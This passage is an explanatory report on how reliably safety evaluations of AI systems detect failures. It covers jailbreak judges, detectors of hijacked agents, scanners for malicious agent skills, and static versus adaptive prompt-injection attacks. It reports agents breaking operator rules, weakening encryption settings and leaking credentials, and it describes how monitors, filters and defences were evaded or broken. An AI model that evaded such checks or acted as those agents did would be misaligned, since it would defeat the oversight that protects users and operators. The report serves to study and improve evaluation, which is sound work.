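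*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. The second set contains 330 answers, 73 of them successful jailbreaks, so the number each judge missed can be calculated from the published rates. JADES missed 6 of the 73, a recall of about 92%. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark was right on 85.5% of the same answers but missed 18 of the 73, a recall of about 75%. Even with that lower recall, the upper bound on the failure rate after 520 clean trials would rise only to 0.76%.

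*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open-weight models and used one judge, StrongREJECT, to pick out the outputs that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of those outputs and found 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges did little better than chance. One of the four, JailJudge, did worse than chance at separating harmful from harmless answers by Llama-3.1-8B under one attack, so no choice of threshold would have fixed this.

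Both studies tested the HarmBench classifier as a judge. Mu found it 88.3% accurate on the first set of labelled answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, it was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma-27B's when the harmful request was put directly. Much of the difference probably comes from how the outputs were selected. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded everything that StrongREJECT had passed, which removed most of the plain refusals, and those are easy to judge. The studies also used different models and attacks, and Mu's two datasets come from the developers of two of the judges that Mu compared. An evaluator could not infer from either study's figures how the classifier performs on a new system under a new attack.

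Because people labelled only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, the study shows how often its flags were wrong but not how many harmful outputs it missed. The researchers considered the other outputs too expensive to label, since most attacks fail and one of their methods makes as many as 10,000 attempts per request.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes. When all the other judges were wrong about an output, the remaining judge's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. Adding more judges therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent, and several judges agreeing that a run is clean is weaker evidence.

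### Detectors of hijacked agents

A hijacked agent has to act through its tools, so a detector can look for successful prompt injections in the agent's log of tool calls. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors that read such logs. Attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases, far more than a security team would expect. The researchers then trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic logs, and tested them under less favourable conditions.

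One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it had an 87.9% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hijacked log above a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing would give 50%. At a threshold set to catch 80% of the attacks in training, it flagged 77.1% of new attacks and 19.2% of the other logs. If only 20 of 1,000 sessions were hijacked, it would catch about 15 and miss about 5, but it would also flag about 188 innocent sessions, roughly 12 false alerts for every true one. Rarity alone lowers precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, but doesn't change recall, the share of attacks that the detector flags.

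Unfamiliar material affects recall. Abbasi and colleagues left one field of work and all its tools out of the training data, retrained their detectors, and tested them on that field. One detector, which represents each step of the log by its meaning, still usually ranked hijacked logs above normal ones (AUROC 0.917 for banking and 0.950 for email). But all its scores had shifted relative to the threshold, which was again set to catch 80% of training attacks. As a result, recall was 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email. A detector can therefore have a good AUROC and still miss most attacks at the threshold in use.

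The most extreme result came from a second benchmark, AgentDojo. A detector based on the words and word pairs in each log had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift, with 76.3% recall and no false alarms. It flagged none of the 2,686 AgentDojo logs, although 2,294 of them (85%) came from agents that had carried out the attacker's goal. Based on the zero flags alone, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been 0.11%, or 0.15% after dividing by the recall measured on AgentDrift.

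The detector had learned how AgentDrift's logs were generated. For example, the token "2026" appeared in 74.2% of the benign training logs and 4.6% of the attacked ones. Abbasi and colleagues also trained the same kind of detector on AgentDojo, where it reached an AUROC of 0.996. That detector seems to have relied on the attacks' wording, since five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of the compromised logs and in none of the benign ones.

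A detector trained on neither benchmark did better. AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta, has a language model check whether each of the agent's actions serves a goal the user did not set. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90.0% of the compromised AgentDojo logs and 17.3% of the benign ones. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88.3% and 3.8%. Both versions missed about one hijacking in ten, and the miss rate on other data may be higher because Meta had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo.

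### Seeding known failures

Seeding extends a positive control to measure recall, the share of real failures that the detector flags. Evaluators mix unmarked transcripts of known failures into the material the detector judges and count how many it flags. If it flags all k of them, the lower 95% confidence bound on recall is 0.05^(1/k), which is about 86% for 20 transcripts and 95% for 59.

An evaluator can bound the true failure rate by dividing the upper bound on the observed rate by the lower bound on the share of failures the detector catches. If the detector catches all 20 seeded failures and finds none in 520 trials, the upper bound on the true rate is 0.67%. This calculation combines two 95% bounds, so it guarantees only 90% confidence overall. An evaluator who wants 95% overall can compute each bound at 97.5%.

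Seeding measures recall only for failures like the ones planted. If the evaluators write blatant examples, the detector will look better than it is. The word-based detector would have shown respectable recall on seeds taken from AgentDrift, even though it misses every failure in AgentDojo. Better seeds are failures by the system under test, in the same format and under the same attacks. Evaluators can collect these by running the attacks with the system's safeguards switched off, though these failures may still be more obvious than those that get past the safeguards.

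Evaluators can also plant markers in the test environment that make failures easier to recognise. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents copy passwords and keys to places where they do not belong during ordinary office and programming tasks, with no attacker involved. The researchers put fake credentials, known as canaries, in the agents' files, databases and web pages. The detector then only had to search an agent's later actions for a canary, or for a piece of one at least ten characters long.

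Some tasks told the agent to copy everything, including credentials, so they serve as a rough positive control. With GPT-5.4, the detector fired in 81% of 63 such runs. Li and colleagues say that in the rest, the agent never transferred the credential value, for instance because it did not finish the task.

Li and colleagues also report a 0% unsafe rate for 147 GPT-5.4 runs in a "benign" version of the environment. This is not a measurement, because their labelling software counts those runs as safe by rule, whether or not the detector finds a match. They explain this, but someone who saw only the 0% could easily mistake it for evidence that the agent had been careful.

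### Auditing the clean cases

String matching cannot detect a credential that the agent has encoded, paraphrased or summarised. To look for such cases, Li and colleagues gave a language model judge 150 of the 698 runs that their detector had passed. The judge flagged 12, or 8.0% (95% confidence interval 4.6% to 13.5%). At that rate, it would flag about 56 of all 698 runs, with a confidence interval of about 32 to 94.

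The 12 runs are disclosures according to the judge's rubric, but none contained a full copy of a canary, so Li and colleagues do not call 8% the detector's false negative rate. Whether the detector should have caught these runs depends on what counts as a failure. The judge may also have been wrong. A judge with an 8% false positive rate would flag 12 of 150 safe runs on average, and even JADES, the best of the judges that Mu tested, had a false positive rate of 5.8% on one dataset.

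The audit also uses the wrong denominator for a false negative rate, which is the share of real failures that the detector missed. The audit gives the share of passed runs that the judge flagged, and the two can be very different. In an invented evaluation with 10,000 answers, the detector flags 40, all of them real failures. The evaluators check a random 300 of the other 9,960 by hand and find 3 more failures. That rate of 1% implies about 100 missed failures among the passed answers. The detector therefore caught only 40 of about 140 failures, so its recall is about 29% and its false negative rate about 71%.

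That estimate is also rough. With 3 failures in 300 answers, the 95% interval for the share of failures runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, which puts the detector's recall between 12% and 66%. When failures are rare, precise estimates need large audits. Evaluators can get a more precise estimate from the same effort by checking more of the answers where they expect misses, such as those with encoded text or scores just below the threshold, if they weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

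An audit of a clean result is a smaller evaluation with a better detector. If reviewers check 300 of the passed cases at random and find no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%, assuming the reviewers miss nothing. That bound is weaker than the 0.57% from 520 automated trials, but it does not depend on the automated detector's recall. An audit of this size would have exposed the word-based detector's failure on AgentDojo almost immediately, since 85% of the logs the detector passed were compromised. The audit would probably find nothing if the detector had missed only one failure in 10,000 answers.

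### Do judges overcount more than they miss?

Much of this evidence suggests that judges report too many failures. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, 78% of StrongREJECT's flags were wrong. Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts, would have ranked first on reported success in one of the study's comparisons, but it came last once the researchers corrected for false positives. With that many attempts, a judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 1,000 is almost certain to report a success. A clean result from a judge that over-reports failures might therefore seem especially reassuring.

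False positives can offset missed failures only in the total count. Suppose that a judge with the error rates Maple and colleagues measured classifies 1,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe. It flags about 84 of the unsafe answers and 341 of the safe ones. The reported failure rate is 42.5%, more than four times the true 10%, but 16 unsafe answers still pass as safe. If people then check the flagged answers and discard the false positives, the count falls to 84, and the other 16 failures remain hidden because nobody had a reason to read them.

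The detector flagged none of the 520 trials, so it did not overcount on this material, and any errors it made were misses. Even with a false positive rate of only 1%, a run of 520 safe answers would produce no flags about once in 190 tries. When a detector that usually flags too much suddenly flags nothing, the system may be very safe, but the detector may also be unable to read the answers or have stopped working. Adding a few known failures to the answers would help to tell these apart.

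Reducing false alarms can also increase misses, because raising a detector's threshold removes some true positives along with the false ones. Abbasi and colleagues adjusted thresholds on unlabelled logs from a new field so that each detector raised alerts as often as before. At a 2% attack rate, one detector's recall fell to between 12% and 27%.

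## What can a scanner with a fixed list of patterns not find?

A pattern scanner compares its input with a stored list of patterns. The simplest pattern is a signature, a string of bytes or characters taken from a known threat. A rule is more flexible and may match a whole family of strings or a combination, such as code in one file that both reads a password and opens a network connection. Many scanners also decode disguised text before they apply their rules. Each match has a severity or adds to a score, and the scanner flags the item if either is high enough.

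"Clean" means only that no rule matched, or that the matches stayed below the threshold. The scanner reports the same result for a harmless file and for a threat that nobody has written a rule for.

Much of the recent evidence comes from agent skills. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Since an agent follows a skill's instructions with its own access to files and accounts, a malicious skill can do serious damage. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, ran six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. Four of them can work from rules alone:

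| Scanner, rules only | Malicious skills blocked | Benign skills blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub's own rule engine | 7.4% | 0% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | 52.0% | 17.3% |
| skillscan-security | 85.1% | 50.4% |

The 85.1% leaves out 53 malicious skills on which the scan ended in an error. If those count as misses, the figure is 80.0%.

ClawHub's engine blocked no benign skills, so in this test a block was strong evidence of malice. But if one skill in ten were malicious, a clean verdict from that engine would lower the chance that a skill was malicious only from 10% to 9.3%. A clean verdict from skillscan-security would lower it to 3.2%, but that scanner also blocked half of the benign skills.

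Yang and colleagues looked for the cause of each of the 820 misses by ClawHub's engine. In 628 cases, its rules did not cover the malicious behaviour. In another 174, the attack consisted of instructions in ordinary language. Only 10 were cases where a rule matched but the engine rated the match too low to block the skill. On a dataset whose attacks are written in ordinary language, skill-scanner's rules caught 7.5% of the malicious skills. When a language model (Qwen3.6) also read the skills, skill-scanner caught 96.8%.

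### Why no scanner can be perfect

Better rules and better models can reduce the misses, but they provably cannot eliminate every error. The computer scientist Fred Cohen published the proof in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984). Cohen's *Computer Viruses* (1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, sometimes an altered one, into their code.

Suppose someone has written a program D that correctly reports whether any given program is a virus. Then an attacker can write a program C that runs D on C itself and infects another program only if D reports that C is not a virus.

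- If D reports that C is a virus, C infects nothing. C is then not a virus, and D is wrong.
- If D reports that C is not a virus, C infects another program. C is then a virus, and D is wrong again.

So D cannot exist. The same construction works for any other harmful behaviour that a program can switch on or off according to D's answer.

The result shows only that every scanner for programs in general must get at least one program wrong or fail to give an answer. It does not show that the errors are common, or that they must be missed viruses. A scanner that flags every program misses no viruses, though it would be useless in practice. The result also does not apply to restricted systems, such as Cohen's example of a system that can only display files. Nothing on that system can modify a file, so "no infection is possible" is correct for every file it holds.

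A complete check is also possible for a restricted class of threats. The sample virus in Cohen's 1984 text marks each infected file by writing 1234567 on its first line. A scanner that checks the first line for that number will catch every copy. If an attacker changes the marker to 123456, the same scanner will miss every copy of the new version. It fails because the new marker isn't on its list, not because of the limits of computation, and most misses by real pattern scanners have the same cause.

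### Three scanners on one catalogue

If different scanners mostly flagged the same skills, that would be some reason to think they had missed little. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published the results of three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills, using the latest public version of each as of 31 May 2026. The team works for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

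| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged | Flagged by this scanner alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) | 1,821 |
| Static analysis | Patterns in code and text | 4,434 (6.6%) | 805 |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and declared capabilities, partly with a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) | 26,527 |

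Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one scanner, 81.9% were flagged by only one. Only 468 skills, or 0.69% of the catalogue, were flagged by all three. For any pair of scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of the skills that either flagged.

These percentages partly reflect how much SkillSpector flags. It accounts for 91% of the skills with a single flag. The 10.4% is the overlap between SkillSpector and static analysis, which would have been at most 13.5% if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. SkillSpector flagged 79% of those skills, compared with the 49% expected by chance.

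VirusTotal and static analysis flagged similar numbers of skills, so their disagreement is more informative. They flagged 586 skills in common. A registry that relied on static analysis alone would have passed the other 4,639 of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged.

The scanners also specialise. ClawHub's final verdict comes from a language model that receives all three scanners' results along with other information about the skill. Of the 206 skills the model classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14, while 50 had no flag from any scanner. Of the 25,504 it classified as suspicious, VirusTotal had flagged 3,228 and SkillSpector 19,209. Because the model used the scanners' results, its verdicts are not an independent check on the scanners.

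### Can the overlap show how much both scanners missed?

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by a method called capture–recapture. They catch 100 fish, mark them and put them back. Later they catch 80 fish and find marks on 20. Since a quarter of the second catch is marked, the 100 marked fish are probably about a quarter of the population, which makes 400 fish. In general,

total ≈ n₁ × n₂ / overlap,

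where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two catches. The same reasoning can estimate how many flaws two testers have missed, given how many each found and how many they found in common.

For VirusTotal and static analysis, the formula gives

5,225 × 4,434 / 586 ≈ 39,535.

Together, the two scanners flagged 9,073 distinct skills. The data do not support taking the estimate literally, which would mean that 59% of the catalogue was dangerous and that both scanners had missed more than 30,000 dangerous skills.

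A flag is not a confirmed threat, and Koc and colleagues describe a positive result as evidence to weigh. *After the Party*, a 2026 study by Xiong and Zhang, examined a later snapshot of ClawHub and found that nearly all flags were "suspicious" rather than "malicious". The language model scanner labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious, and VirusTotal labelled 4,643 suspicious and 210 malicious.

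False alarms can greatly inflate the estimate. Suppose a catalogue of the same size held 100 dangerous skills, and two scanners each found all 100 but also flagged 900 harmless skills at random. Both scanners would flag the 100 dangerous skills and about 12 of the same harmless ones. The formula would give 1,000 × 1,000 / 112, or about 8,900 dangerous skills, even though neither scanner had missed any.

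If VirusTotal and static analysis had each flagged skills at random, they would have shared about 343 flags, and the formula would have returned 67,453, the size of the catalogue. They actually shared 1.7 times as many, so the estimate of 39,535 is just the size of the catalogue divided by 1.7.

Capture–recapture also assumes that being caught by one scanner doesn't change a threat's chance of being caught by the other. VirusTotal mainly detects known malware in bundled files, while static analysis also flags problems such as exposed passwords and risky commands. A skill with one of these problems may not have the other, which makes the overlap smaller and the estimate higher. When two scanners both find the obvious threats and both miss the subtle ones, the estimate is too low. A threat that neither scanner could ever detect isn't counted in any of the three numbers in the formula.

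The method is more useful when two testers search the same system for the same kind of flaw and confirm each finding. Even then, the estimate covers only flaws that the testers' techniques could find.

### What people found in skills that had passed

Xiong and Zhang took a more direct approach, sampling 180 skills from the 276 whose files they could match exactly to an archived copy. Two reviewers with experience in software security examined the sample without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their disagreements by discussion. The reviewers flagged a skill if it gave a definite reason for human review, which is a lower standard than showing that it was malicious.

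In results weighted to the 276 skills, the language model scanner caught 61.1% of those that needed a flag, VirusTotal 25.1% and static analysis 21.7%. Among the skills that all three scanners had passed, the reviewers judged that 24.2% needed a flag. The 276 are not a random sample of ClawHub, so that percentage does not apply to the whole registry, but it does show that the three scanners together can miss many concerns.

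ClawHub also failed to block five confirmed malicious skills, which Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found between February and May 2026. OpenClaw has since deleted them. There may have been more, because five is only the number that one team found.

### Written policies are lists too

A policy that prohibits certain actions by an agent can have the same gap as a scanner's rules. *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) studied agents that edit servers' security settings. Some servers use post-quantum encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Removing it causes no visible fault today because nobody yet has a quantum computer that could exploit the change.

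Han gave the agents a policy that named five strategies for removing this protection. In 200 runs with those strategies, no agent removed it. Han then tried a harmful change to how long encryption keys stay in use. The policy did not name this change, and the agents made it in 23 of 40 runs.

The exact formula gives an upper bound of 1.5% for 200 clean runs. That bound was valid for the five named strategies, but an evaluator who tested only those could easily have read it as a bound on harmful changes to encryption in general. Han tested only one unnamed harm, so the 23 of 40 (57.5%) is not an estimate of the typical failure rate for harms outside the list.

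Han also used a phrase matcher to check whether the agents' reports on their own work mentioned that the change had weakened security. The matcher searched 150 reports for a fixed set of phrases and found none. But it also found nothing in the test sentence "post-quantum protection is lost", because the nearest pattern on its list was "loses PQ protection". Han therefore describes the matcher's recall as unknown and treats the zero as a lower bound on how often the agents disclosed the problem.

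### How a test set can overstate detection

A scanner's measured recall depends on the examples in the test set. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*. The protocol is a standard way of connecting language models to tools. CASCADE applies rules to each incoming text and compares it with 565 stored examples. On 5,000 test texts, it flagged 94.8% of the malicious ones, including those it referred to a person. Without its optional language model reviewer, it blocked only 51 texts outright and referred 68.5% of all the texts.

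Extra copies of attacks that a scanner already catches can raise its measured recall. If a scanner catches 60 of 100 different attacks, adding 100 copies of one of those 60 to the test set raises its measured recall from 60% to 80%, though it detects nothing new. Heavy duplication is common in this field. One collection that Yang and colleagues used shrank from 703 malicious skills to 193 when they removed the copies.

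In the CASCADE test set, 1,351 of the 5,000 texts were surplus copies, but removing them lowered recall only slightly, from 94.8% to 94.6%. The repetition mainly affected the sample size, because Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had at most 1,286 independent cases once they grouped each text with its copies and variants.

Templates distorted the result much more. About two thirds of the test texts were other texts placed inside one of five fixed templates. Four of the templates held only malicious texts and had suspicious wording of their own, and the fifth held only harmless texts. A rule that checked only whether a text began with one of the four malicious templates caught 72.8% of all the malicious texts with no false alarms. The 93 patterns in CASCADE's rule engine alone caught 61.1%.

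The full system caught 86.0% of malicious texts when they stood alone and 98.0% when the same texts were inside templates. On the part of the test set with no templates or duplicates, recall was 85.8%, so the system missed 14.2% of attacks, nearly three times the 5.2% it missed on the full set. It may miss a larger share of new attacks, because the researchers developed it on the same 5,000 texts.

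Of the 561 distinct stored examples, 412 also appeared word for word in the test set. This is a further problem because a system can recognise a text it has stored without being able to recognise a similar attack. Nine in ten of the matching test texts had no template and so belonged to the hardest part of the test. Removing all the matching texts made the test easier, and recall rose slightly to 94.9%, so the overlap may still have helped CASCADE. Among malicious texts without templates, CASCADE caught 92.4% of those that matched a stored example and 83.2% of the rest. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the overlap may not explain the whole nine-point gap.

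### What pattern rules do well

The most obvious advantage of a scanner with a fixed list of patterns is speed. In tests by Yang and colleagues, ClawHub's rule engine took 0.05 seconds per skill, while the scanners that used a language model averaged between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes. Checking 67,453 skills one after another would take the rule engine about 56 minutes and the fastest language model scanner about 16 days. A registry that uses rules can therefore rescan its whole catalogue whenever somebody adds a rule.

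Rules also give repeatable results. The CASCADE test set contained 1,120 groups of identical texts, and the rule engine made the same decision on every text within a group. The language model reviewer gave conflicting verdicts in 23 of the 360 groups whose texts all went to it, even with its sampling temperature set to zero. If a rule engine's result changes between two scans, somebody must have changed the rules, the settings or the file, and an evaluator can find out which.

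An exact signature finds every unaltered copy of a known malicious file that the scanner reads. A clean scan therefore means that none of the scanned files is identical to any file on the list. This is useful against attackers who publish the same malicious package many times.

These strengths are a good reason to run rules alongside a slower method. In skill-scanner, a language model can add to the rules' findings but cannot remove any. Adding the model raised recall from 36.1% to between 88.1% and 95.1%, depending on the model, but also raised the share of benign skills blocked from 12.0% to between 16.6% and 17.8%.

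## Does resisting a fixed set of attacks predict resisting an attacker who adapts?

Someone who wants to publish a malicious skill can run a public scanner on it first, change whatever triggered a rule, and try again until the scan comes back clean. A static test does not include an attacker like this. Evaluators replay a fixed set of published attacks, usually ones that worked on an earlier system, and count how many still work. The MLCommons benchmark, which rewrites its prompts with known jailbreaks, is a static test. In an adaptive test, the attacker searches for an attack that works against the particular defence being tested and revises each attempt based on the system's response, often after reading a description of how the defence works.

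A static test measures how many existing attacks a system stops, while an adaptive test measures whether an attacker with a given amount of time, money and access can find any attack that works. For language models, the first result is a poor predictor of the second, because defences that stop old attacks mostly do not stop new ones.

### Twelve defences, retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to succeed and gave it ample computing power.

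| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate model | Protect AI | above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
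| | Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a check that the attacker is not supposed to know | MELON | 95% |
| | Data Sentinel | above 80% |

The MELON figure is for an attacker who knew exactly how the defence worked. An attacker without that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time. The Data Sentinel figure is the model's accuracy on a task the attacker substituted for the user's. It is about the same as the attacker would achieve with no defence.

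Three of the defences were tested against both static and adaptive attacks on the same benchmark, AgentDojo. The benchmark's built-in attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign.

Part of the jump from 1% to 95% comes from the number of attempts. A static rate is the share of fixed attacks that work, while an adaptive rate is the share of targets for which the attacker eventually finds one that works. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance, an attacker who learned nothing would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300 attempts. But the attackers did learn. Against Data Sentinel, the automated attacker did badly at first, then found a few attempts that partly worked and improved rapidly.

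Nasr and colleagues attribute the gap largely to overfitting. Developers often build a defence using examples of known attacks, then test it on attacks of the same kind, but a real attacker can use an unfamiliar attack.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants beat all 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five defences. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants collectively succeeded in 100%. A failed automated search is therefore weak evidence that people would also fail, although the competition had hundreds of people attacking rather than one program.

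An adaptive attacker can also find flaws in the scoring. One of the automated attackers learned to get high scores by repeating a string, which showed nothing about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. They warn against using their figures to rank the defences because they tested the defences on different benchmarks and with different methods.

*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) describes a larger public competition with a similar outcome. For a month on the Gray Swan Arena platform, anyone could try to make 50 AI agents break their operators' rules. The agents used models from ten laboratories. Participants made more than 2 million attempts, of which about 60,000 (roughly 3%) succeeded, and every agent broke its rules at least once. An evaluator who sampled a few dozen of those attempts could easily have seen no violation.

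### The filter that never leaked

One kind of defence did survive an adaptive attacker in a later study. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, put three secrets, such as an access token, in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. They tested nine configurations: no defence, each of six defences alone, all six together, and all but the output filter. The attacker sent ten messages per round, used the responses to plan the next round, and made more than 20,000 attacks in total. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, was both the attacker and the target.

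After 25 rounds, many defences looked strong. The "sandwich" defence, which puts security rules at both the start and the end of the instructions, had leaked only one phrase. In longer runs, every defence except the output filter had a severe leak. Screening of incoming messages failed in round 39, and written security rules failed in round 49. Marking user text with delimiters lasted until round 84, ranking instructions by priority until round 247, and the sandwich defence until round 277.

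Before round 277, the sandwich defence had withstood 2,760 attacks without a severe leak. Under the rule of three, that would put the upper bound on the rate of severe leaks at about 0.11%. The failure that followed is consistent with this bound, since it was one success in about 2,770 attacks, but one success was all the attacker needed to get the secrets.

The output filter is ordinary program code that blocks any response containing text from the model's instructions. Deep and colleagues ran three 500-round campaigns against the filter alone and three against all the defences together. They report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, but they also describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would total 30,000. The 15,000 may be the figure for each configuration.

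If the 15,000 failed attacks had been independent, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate would be 0.02%. But the attacker chose each round's messages in light of earlier responses, so the campaign is a better unit than the single attack. Three campaigns against the filter alone failed, which puts the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such campaign would succeed at 63%. Pooling all six failed campaigns lowers the bound to 39%, assuming that the other defences made no difference.

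The detector that scored the attacks was also poorly suited to finding the filter's failures. The filter blocks exact copies of text from the instructions, and the detector mainly checked for exact copies too. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a secret the model had reworded or encoded could get past both, and such a leak would have scored zero. The attacker also used this score to decide which attempts to develop further, so the score did not steer it toward leaks that the filter cannot block.

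The result supports a narrower claim, that an attacker who sends single messages, sees only the replies and makes up to 5,000 attempts is unlikely to get a word-for-word copy of a secret past this filter. That protection is useful, and it follows mostly from how the filter works. The test did not cover attacks that build up over several messages. Deep and colleagues include staff of Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's product.

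The scores also complicate the conclusion that only output filtering held. Without the filter, the other five defences together leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but no leak scored above 0.10. A single secret counts for 0.30, so none of those leaks contained a complete secret in a form the scorer could recognise.

### How much is a failed campaign worth?

Kaur measures how strongly a failed attack campaign should count as evidence of safety. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against a system with elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against a system with acceptable risk. One failed campaign then carries

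|log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

bits of evidence. Each bit halves the odds that the system has elevated risk.

Suppose the campaign succeeds against 90% of high-risk systems (q₁ = 0.9) and 10% of acceptable ones (q₀ = 0.1). A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable, which amounts to 3.17 bits of evidence. Someone who started with even odds would now put the chance that the system is high-risk at 10%. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence, if high-risk systems failed on one prompt in 1,000 and acceptable ones on one in 2,000.

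If q₁ is still 0.9 but q₀ is 0.85, the campaign fails against 10% of high-risk systems and 15% of acceptable ones, so a failure is only 1.5 times as likely if the system is acceptable. One failure provides 0.58 bits of evidence, and five independent failures provide only 2.92 bits, less than the single failure in the first example. The attack success rate against high-risk systems is 90% in both examples, which is why Kaur considers that rate alone a poor measure of a red team's value. The probabilities in both examples are hypothetical.

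Here too, a whole campaign counts as one trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, may spend all 100 pursuing the same mistaken idea, so counting them as 100 trials would overstate the evidence. To get a second trial, the evaluators must start again with a different person or random seed and no information from the first campaign.

To estimate q₁, evaluators must run the same campaign against positive controls and count how often it succeeds. If it succeeds against ten out of ten controls, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is 74%. With q₀ at 0.1, a failure against the system under test would then provide at least 1.8 bits of evidence, compared with 3.17 bits if q₁ were known to be 0.9. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report how often their attacks succeed against those models.

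Nasr and colleagues showed that the defences were vulnerable, so their work can serve as a control for the earlier static tests. An adaptive attacker beats MetaSecAlign 96% of the time, but a static attack succeeds only 2% of the time, so the static attack's q₁, its chance of success against a vulnerable system, is 0.02. Even if that attack never succeeded against an acceptable system, one failed attempt would provide only 0.03 bits of evidence that the system being tested is acceptable.

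A control should use the same attacker as the real test. Deep and colleagues also attacked three models with only their default safety settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 leaked all their instructions within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reach its worst leak. Because each model attacked a copy of itself, the experiment cannot show whether Claude was better at resisting or worse at attacking.

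Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a system already known to be acceptable, and none of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke is an obvious candidate. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on q₀, which gives a lower bound on the evidence. If a model can detect that it is being tested and changes its behaviour, the campaign may be less likely to succeed against that model than against the reference model. The campaign's failure would then be weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

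### The same network against a newer attacker

A clean result can become outdated even if nobody changes the system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (1 December 2026) describes a network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, but the company's newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

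Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated technical problem. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 78%. A network owner who had tested only with GPT-5.6 Sol would have seen a clean result, which would have correctly described what that model could do.

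The details of the test matter for what the successes show. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026) gives the following conditions:

- **Target:** a small network on the company's own premises, split into corporate, management and research sections. It had no real users and no cloud identity service. The models had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of an administrator in the research section.
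- **Defences in place:** single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on the computers.
- **Defences missing:** a security team or any other active response to the attack. AISI had also turned off a set of Windows protections for stored credentials because they worked poorly in the simulation, and the software patches dated from before September 2026.
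- **Attacker:** a model working without human help and with its safeguards disabled. It had no login details, but a mistake in the router's settings let it reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

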